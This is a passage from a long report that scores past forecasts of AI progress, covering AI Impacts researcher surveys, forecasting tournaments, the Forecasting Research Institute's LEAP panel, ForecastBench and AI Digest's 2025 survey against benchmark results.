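Alexander suspects that many respondents had no view until AI Impacts asked. A researcher who works on computer vision or robot arms may never have considered when machines will do everything, so she makes up an answer on the spot, and small changes in wording can have large effects. This is probably the best explanation, because definitions cannot explain why respondents gave different answers in the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which used exactly the same milestone.

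The 2042 date averages many conflicting curves and depends on one wording and two question formats, so it shouldn't be read as the year in which AI researchers believe HLMI will arrive. The HLMI date became 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, but switching to the question about occupations makes the latest date 56 years later. Changes between rounds are more informative than the dates themselves because the wording stayed the same, and the dates for both questions became much earlier after 2022.

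### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Forecasts of HLMI cannot be scored yet, but AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. In early 2023, Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts for 32 of these milestones. AI Impacts had defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year, so he treated any milestone that an AI had publicly met by February 2023 as feasible by February 2022, about five and a half years after the survey.

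He judged that ten of the 32 had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Readers then persuaded him to change two judgements. He had counted beating the best human players of the video game StarCraft II as a success, but the AI had beaten one of the very best players only when that player was under heavy restrictions. He had not counted explaining moves in a computer game, but found that ChatGPT could explain its moves in Scrabble. The number of successes stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose to 0.21.

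Levermore also tested whether the researchers would have done better with earlier or later dates. The table shows his results after the two corrections.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every waiting time multiplied by 1.5 | 0.26 |
| Every waiting time multiplied by 1.2 | 0.25 |
| The researchers' own dates | 0.21 |
| Every waiting time divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Every waiting time divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |
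| The researchers' dates, shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

The researchers were thus about right on the overall pace of progress, but less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Anyone who gave all 32 milestones the same probability, anywhere from 25% to 40%, would have scored 0.21 or 0.22, about as well as the researchers. Four of the eight milestones that the researchers considered at least 50% likely had happened, compared with six of the other 24, so their forecasts did contain some information about the order. But 32 questions are too few to measure this difference well.

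Levermore's method also required rough choices. If researchers gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he scored their forecast as 10%. He worried that this was unfair to them, but drawing a straight line between their stated points gives nearly the same score.

Deciding which milestones have been met is a bigger problem. One dispute concerned the milestone for writing simple Python code, such as a program that sorts a list. The system was supposed to get only a description of the task and some examples, but OpenAI's Codex had been trained on public code that contains many sorting programs. Levermore decided that the restriction applied only to what the system received after training, and counted the milestone as met. Alexander's list of successes matches Levermore's, except that Alexander also counted the high-school essay. Levermore had found no essay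 written entirely by ChatGPT that got high marks.

### The 2022 milestones

Researchers did far worse when AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. Alexander found that nine of the milestones had happened by 2023, all earlier than the researchers' median dates. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

| Milestone | Met, by Alexander's count | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 |
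|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

AI had already met three of the nine milestones when the researchers answered, including playing poker and writing simple Python code. Respondents may have assumed that AI Impacts would not ask about something that already existed, and so interpreted the question as asking for something harder. Alexander checked this explanation against five milestones that AI had not yet met during the survey, but that ChatGPT met about three months after it closed. The researchers had still expected those to take between four and ten years.

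He suggests that respondents choose a waiting time that sounds right for how hard a task seems, whatever the year, so a task of medium difficulty always seems five or ten years away. In 2016 this was about right for several milestones, but by 2022 similar tasks were months away or already done, so the same habit produced bad forecasts. The dates fit this explanation only partly. If researchers had simply repeated their waiting times, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys, but the median change was three years.

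The nine misses were not independent, since five came from a single product and three more show that researchers had not noticed or had discounted progress already made. But it is worrying that people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences thought simple Python code was three years away when Codex could already write it. Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which researchers expected AI to manage the tasks and the order in which it did. Luck therefore probably contributed a good deal to the 2016 score.

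The 2023 survey added milestones closer to what coding agents do. Grace and colleagues report that researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a large language model by 2028. METR's 2026 time-horizon measurements suggest that both tasks may have become feasible before 2028, which would be consistent with the forecast.

### Forecasts about mathematics

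Researchers' forecasts changed most in mathematics between 2016 and 2022. In 2016 they expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, in 2051. By 2022 they expected this in 2027. Their forecast for when AI would prove new theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals moved from 2066 to 2037.

Even the revised theorem date may be much too late. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, only one of which had an accepted solution. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reported the announcement a day later, along with rival claims from mathematicians who had worked independently of OpenAI but also relied on advanced AI models. One day is too short for other mathematicians to check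 such a proof, so the report doesn't establish that the solution is correct.

If the proof is correct, AI has solved a problem much harder than a typical journal theorem, 11 years before the date in the 2022 survey and 40 years before the one in the 2016 survey. For these forecasts, how much of the work the models did matters far more than whether OpenAI or its rivals deserve the credit. The survey milestone also requires the AI to come up with the theorems, whereas people chose the Millennium Problems long ago. One proof would therefore not quite settle the question, but it would suggest that the 2037 forecast was much too late.

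### Who answers the surveys

Most researchers invited to take these surveys do not respond. Alexander gives response rates of 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, and the rate was 15% in 2023. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 responded, or 10%. Portfolio reported that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these responses after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

Because so few researchers responded, the result depends heavily on whether the other 90% would have given similar answers. For example, if respondents give HLMI by 2042 a 50% chance on average, but non-respondents would have said 40%, the average for everyone would be 41%. A reader called lilly argued in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that researchers who do not worry about AI's risks may be less likely to open the survey and would answer differently.

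In the FAQ, Grace replies to such objections that a response rate of about 10% is normal for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations, and that a similar survey of AI researchers got only 4%. But respondents may be atypical even if the response rate is normal. Her comparison of respondents with non-respondents is more useful. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average researcher, and those who did answer expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the combined date earlier. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be overrepresented, which could make the combined date too early. Grace can't check this directly, because she can look up where non-respondents studied but not when they expect HLMI.

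The surveys also probably include too few people from the leading AI companies. These companies now publish less at the six venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, so fewer of their staff are invited. In interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than staff at the leading companies. Including more company staff would therefore probably make the survey's dates earlier, though 25 interviews are too few to show by how much. The earlier dates would not necessarily be more accurate. Company researchers see models before the public does, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join these companies.

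AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after researchers answered the survey in December 2024. The respondents had not seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results should be out soon. The 2023 results took only about three months to appear.

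## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments pay people for accuracy, which gives them a reason to think harder than they would in an unpaid survey. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid people on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. The two most important were MATH, which contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level.

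The forecasters expected much slower progress than occurred. The blog Planned Obsolescence reported in 2023 that they had expected a top score of about 13% on MATH in June 2022 and thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20%. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU, they expected a top score of 57%, and the result was 68%.

The MATH result appeared on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so the forecast of 13% would have been too high. A single release can change a benchmark record that much, so any point estimate is partly a guess about release dates. The forecasters' worse mistake was giving almost no probability to such a jump. The prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, but Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, the team of forecasters, around $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Even for that year, the team gave a score above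 50% only about a 25% chance.

Some forecasters did better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared forecasts for June 2023 and ranked the Metaculus crowd first and himself just behind. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt acknowledged that two results are very few, but they show that people could forecast these benchmarks reasonably well once they had seen one large jump.

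### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI timeline forecasts with FRI. The questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later the two groups tried to persuade each other. Most people who finished spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

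FRI promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 could not be scored for decades, so FRI also paid bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. It wanted to find out whether these skills are early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues. Both differences make it harder to treat their forecasts as those of experts in general.

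Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of argument. Several participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime.

People who changed their forecasts did not always improve them. FRI asked how much the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's post pointed out that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussion. Both groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the post with Kelsey Piper, expected a single run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

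### Scoring the AI questions

By mid-2025 FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned what AI systems could do: the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, and the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

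| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A benchmark score can take many values, so the probability of any exact score is close to zero. The percentages make sense as the chance that a model would score at least as high as it did or, for the Olympiad, that AI would win gold at least as early as it did. For example, if a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will score 85% or more, and it scores exactly 85%, her probability for the observed outcome is 10%.

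Results should fall in the top tenth of a well-calibrated forecaster's distribution a tenth of the time, and in the top half half of the time. Her percentages over many questions should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and average about 50%. Both groups' averages were well below 50%, so both expected slower progress than occurred.

It is possible to work out how unlucky a calibrated group would have to be to do this badly. If four such percentages are independent, the chance that they add up to s or less is

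s⁴ / 24 (for s no greater than 1)

The superforecasters' four probabilities add up to 0.389, and the experts' add up to 0.985. If the questions were independent, the chance of the actual outcomes would be about 1 in 1,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 4% by the experts'. But the questions were far from independent, since better language models raised the results on all of them. If the four were effectively a single question, the chances would be about 10% and 25%. The true chances lie between these extremes, so the case that superforecasters misjudged AI is fairly strong, while the experts' results could more easily be bad luck.

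The Olympiad forecasts can be scored with the rules for yes-or-no questions, taking the event to be a gold medal by July 2025.

| | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Always answering 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups did very badly on this question, and their Brier scores are about equally poor. Their logarithmic scores differ more, because the experts gave the event 3.7 times as much probability as the other group did. A reader who had trusted both groups equally would have reason, on this question alone, to favour the experts by about 79 to 21. But one question can't show that either group was badly calibrated.

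### Equal accuracy overall

The experts' advantage on AI disappears when all 38 questions are combined. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts had expected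 more change than the superforecasters in AI too, and there it made their forecasts more accurate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat either the no-change method or an extension of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for those questions, but it would have worked very badly for MATH.

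Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Errors partly cancel out when some forecasts are too high and others too low. For example, suppose five people predict a benchmark score as 30%, 45%, 58%, 70% and 95%, and the result is 60%. They are wrong by 18 points on average, but their median is wrong by only two. If they had all predicted too low, at 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, the median would be wrong by 20 points, the same as their average error. Combining forecasts doesn't correct a mistake that most forecasters share, and most participants shared one on AI. FRI found only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change method, and none that they beat the trend.

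The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. FRI found that every correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ consistently from the least accurate quarter in their views of these risks.

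This result is of limited value because the accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about carbon capture, hydrogen and bioweapons. Someone who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen therefore looks average. Scores on the AI questions alone would be more relevant to AI risk, but the four AI questions are too few and too closely related to rank anyone.

The same caution applies to the tournament's AGI dates. FRI asked when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields of expertise, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Only nine of those experts specialised in AI, so recruiting a few different specialists could have changed their median considerably. The answers also depended on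 the wording. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or a comparably profound transformation, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

### The LEAP panel

The tournament's forecasts stopped in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In June 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run until 2028 with new questions every month. FRI can therefore score the same people often and see how they change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends much the same approach, with frequent tournaments about AI milestones six to 24 months away.

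The panel began with over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies. FRI also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The different groups of experts gave very similar forecasts. When FRI compared these groups in pairs, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of comparisons.

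FRI misreported one of the panel's first results. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. But it had asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem after criticising the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), and the blogger titotal worked out the consequences and reported them to FRI.

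An expected share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 20% chance, and that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would if it did not. She should expect a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another expert who is certain that progress will be moderate would also answer 26% if he expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake.

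FRI corrected the wording, so the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Asking about votes was sensible because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress was, but anyone can count votes. Even so, nobody knows what the 23% measures, because at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question and others probably did too. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. It included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, so people who expected less had no suitable answer. These problems affect one of the 18 questions and don't affect the benchmark forecasts, whose outcomes don't depend on the panel's opinion.

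### The panel's forecasts and the results

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with events in October 2026. The table draws mainly on his comparison.

| Measure | What most of the panel expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | Under 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
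| LiveCodeBench Pro, best score | Well under 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | About 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. The 32% and 23% in the table are Todd's forecasts, which he describes as higher than most. In the panel's first rounds, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. By Todd's figures, AI saturated it in about September 2026.

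LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive-programming problems, sorted by difficulty. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the median expert's forecast for 2026 as 14% on the hard problems. Todd's 53% is comparable only if it also refers to the hard problems, because models score much better on easy ones. If it does, AI passed the panel's forecast for the end of 2026 about a year early. The panel answered in November and December 2025, so many members were probably working from an old score. If so, they failed to check the current score, which is much easier to fix than poor foresight.

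The time-horizon forecast was a smaller mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 27 minutes in December 2025. Reaching three hours from there takes 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months at one doubling every four months, so the forecast of three hours by the end of 2026 was close to the recent trend. Progress was then faster than the trend. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 may also have added slightly to the gap between the forecast and the result.

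The forecast about work was more cautious. Most panellists expected generative AI to assist 4% of working hours in the United States at the end of 2025. They were in effect predicting no growth, since the share was already about 4.1% in November 2024.

### The panel's date for AGI

In June 2026 FRI published the panel's AGI forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. FRI defined AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation whose work is mainly non-physical. It again asked about the panel's future opinion, this time whether most members would agree that such AI existed.

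The median forecast was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports can easily omit this condition, which makes the forecast dates sound earlier than they are. A forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and 2050 as the median year if it arrives by then, gives it only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050, so her unconditional median is later than 2050.

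The 2050 date is eight years later than the 2042 date for HLMI from AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, although the panel had seen over a year more of progress. HLMI is also harder in one respect, because it includes physical tasks. The panel's experts may be more cautious than the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys, but the gap doesn't establish this, because the two groups answered very different questions and AI Impacts' figures vary greatly with wording. FRI wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

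### AI against the superforecasters

FRI also asked the panel when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark FRI uses to measure this. A program keeps generating new questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others concern data such as share prices and weather.

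When FRI announced an update to the benchmark in October 2025, it mentioned a recent podcast on which the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two (Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*). The panel's answers, published by FRI in February 2026, fell between the two. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

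Many superforecasters thought this would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects their objections. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, so FRI has to compare answers to different questions, using a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions reward quick access to data more than judgement. FRI also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually pass the mark by luck. These objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in them because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

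In July 2026 FRI announced that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, about two years earlier than the superforecasters had predicted. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. If these reports are right, Cowen's forecast was much closer than Silver's.

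The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median both came close to the market price on market questions, so their parity on these questions may only mean that both stayed near it. ForecastBench gives every forecaster the current price, which is itself a good forecast. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026 had done worse than if they had simply copied the price, and that none had done better by more than luck could explain. With so many forecasters, around 26 would seem to beat the market at the usual 5% significance level even if none had any skill.

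In another respect, the comparison puts AI at a disadvantage. The superforecasters' score is the median of a crowd's forecasts, and in the 2022 tournament taking the median improved accuracy by about a standard deviation. A reader of FRI's October 2025 announcement complained that it compared this median with a single forecast from each model. Makers of forecasting systems have since started combining several forecasts too. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winning systems in an autumn 2025 tournament did so.

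### Whether nearly everyone was too slow

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public were furthest off and experts did somewhat better, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

He is right about the direction of the panel's errors. All four results in the table above, and the revenue of the leading AI companies, were higher than most of the panel expected. If the panel's median forecasts had been well calibrated, each result would have been equally likely to fall above or below the median, and five independent results would all fall above it about one time in 32. The five results were hardly independent, however, so the actual chance was considerably higher.

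Todd compares the groups mainly by their central forecasts, so his article shows less about their calibration. If the time horizon turns out to be six hours, a group that expected three hours but gave six hours a 30% chance made a much better forecast than one that gave it 1%. FRI published such probabilities for the 2022 tournament, so the tournament provides stronger evidence that superforecasters were too confident in slow progress.

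"Almost everyone" also leaves out some good forecasts. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were well calibrated about MATH and MMLU in 2023, though those are only two results. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the score that AI reached, so the information needed for a good forecast was evidently available. That median was higher than the forecasts that Todd and most of the panel gave for the end of 2026.

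The claim that AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected fits tests of mathematics and coding much better than it fits AI's effects on the world. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Progress was not faster on every test, either. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters expected a score of 70.4% in June 2022 on a test of whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberate attempts to fool them, but the best system scored 66.6%.

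The ranking of the groups is less certain than the general direction. Experts beat superforecasters on all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but the two groups differed little on the LEAP panel. Superforecasters gave the slightly earlier AGI date and came closest on when AI would match human forecasters. That last question is about their own work, which suggests that they underestimate the pace of AI progress mainly where they know little about what current models can do.

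The most recent large miss was in mathematics. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 holds up, the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this record. Some of those who spoke to Astral Codex Ten think the misses between 2022 and 2026 may amount to one piece of bad luck, since good forecasters are sometimes wrong and all AI capabilities rise together. In that case, forecasters should keep their methods and expect AI to surprise them less in future. Others suspect that AI is an exception to the usual rules. Superforecasters typically start from how often something has happened before, then adjust a little for present circumstances. In most fields this works better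 than reasoning from a big idea, but in AI the idea that larger models trained with more computing power keep getting better may have been the better guide.

The second explanation seems more likely. One run of bad luck could explain the errors in the 2022 tournament, in which people made their forecasts before ChatGPT, but not also those of the LEAP panel. The panel's members had seen nearly everything that surprised the tournament's forecasters, and they still underestimated progress. But the panel's results so far cover little more than a year, and if progress slows, forecasters who have just learned to expect surprises could easily overestimate it.

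AI systems that make forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In response to a question from Astral Codex Ten, FRI's researchers said that if such a system is told to assume that people with short timelines are right, it raises its estimates on every AI question without really working out what the assumption implies.

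## The AI Digest survey and the Metaculus questions

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a forecasting survey about 2025 that was open to anyone, as Metaculus is. Both mostly attract people who already follow AI. These forecasters may know current models better than the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists do, but they are less typical of experts in general.

AI Digest's survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received 421 responses, according to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Most respondents came through X and AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

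AI Digest gives the wording of the HLMI question as "every cognitive task", but Epoch AI quotes a version that says "every task" and seems to include robotics. If AI Digest's version is right, these respondents were forecasting an easier milestone than the one in the AI Impacts surveys.

### Benchmark scores in 2025

AI Digest asked people to predict the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Three of the benchmarks have not come up earlier in this report. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. A model scores 0 for leaving the starting code as it was and 1 for matching a strong human solution. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld tests models on simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

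| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points, compared with 40 for a forecast of no change. The median was too low on OSWorld and Cybench, too high on SWE-bench Verified and very close on the other two, so it did not consistently overestimate or underestimate progress.

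The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Some respondents said the benchmark looked hard but did not extrapolate from past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. AI Digest also told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Forecasts made by multiplying 35% by a growth rate would therefore have been too low.

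Respondents had good reasons to expect rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified. Companies tuned their models to it, its tasks suited the new reasoning models, and benchmark scores often climb quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI agreed and was puzzled that the result wasn't closer to 90%. It estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, so it doubted that they had held scores down. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in about 16% of the problems, which makes it much more plausible that they did.

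Two of the other results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from different tests. A few forecasts for RE-Bench were also above the highest possible average, about 1.82.

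### How o3 changed the forecasts

In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and said it had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. That score was already higher than the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. Their median turned out to be about 30 points too low, while the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

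The overall median of 40% was therefore accurate partly by luck. The leaderboard in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists 138 people who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after it. A different mix of early and late respondents with the same opinions would have produced a noticeably worse forecast. The late group also started from an inflated figure, OpenAI's own measurement of 24%. Epoch AI's tests, which decided the final result, gave o3 at most 18.7%.

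OpenAI also reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest did not count this score because it believed the result was the best of five attempts, and a programmer fixing real software has no hidden tests to show which attempt is best. The highest score it accepted that December was 62%. Respondents who started from 71.7% were about ten points above the accepted score, which may have contributed to the overshoot.

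### Intervals

About four in ten respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern about AI | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue of AI companies | 57.7% |

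The five benchmarks average 81%, almost exactly what good calibration would produce. But all 146 intervals for SWE-bench Verified, for example, were checked against a single result, so the table's 906 intervals amount to only seven tests, several of them closely related. Respondents' intervals appear to have been about wide enough for benchmark scores in 2025.

### Risk levels and public concern

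AI Digest also asked respondents for the probability that each of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise by the end of 2025. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated its own models low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of danger.

| Danger | Rise | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes, by Epoch AI's account |
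| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, as OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score on the three questions with a result is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. That average depends heavily on the question about weapons. A model could reach "high" by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a field such as biology. Many respondents overlooked the second condition and argued that the first was hard to meet. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the second.

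In its spring 2025 update, however, AI Digest had expected to void this question, because OpenAI had replaced the framework in April and redefined the category. Without this question, the average Brier score is 0.14, which would be a good result. The same problem can arise whenever a forecasting question depends on a company's own ratings and the company changes its rules.

Respondents were also wrong about how the public would react. Gallup, a polling company, asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and around 0.4% named advances in computers or technology in late 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%. Some of those who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and safety concerns to alarm people. Respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue, which was almost double their forecast.

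### Short and long timelines

AI Digest's respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. A difference that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good at forecasting.

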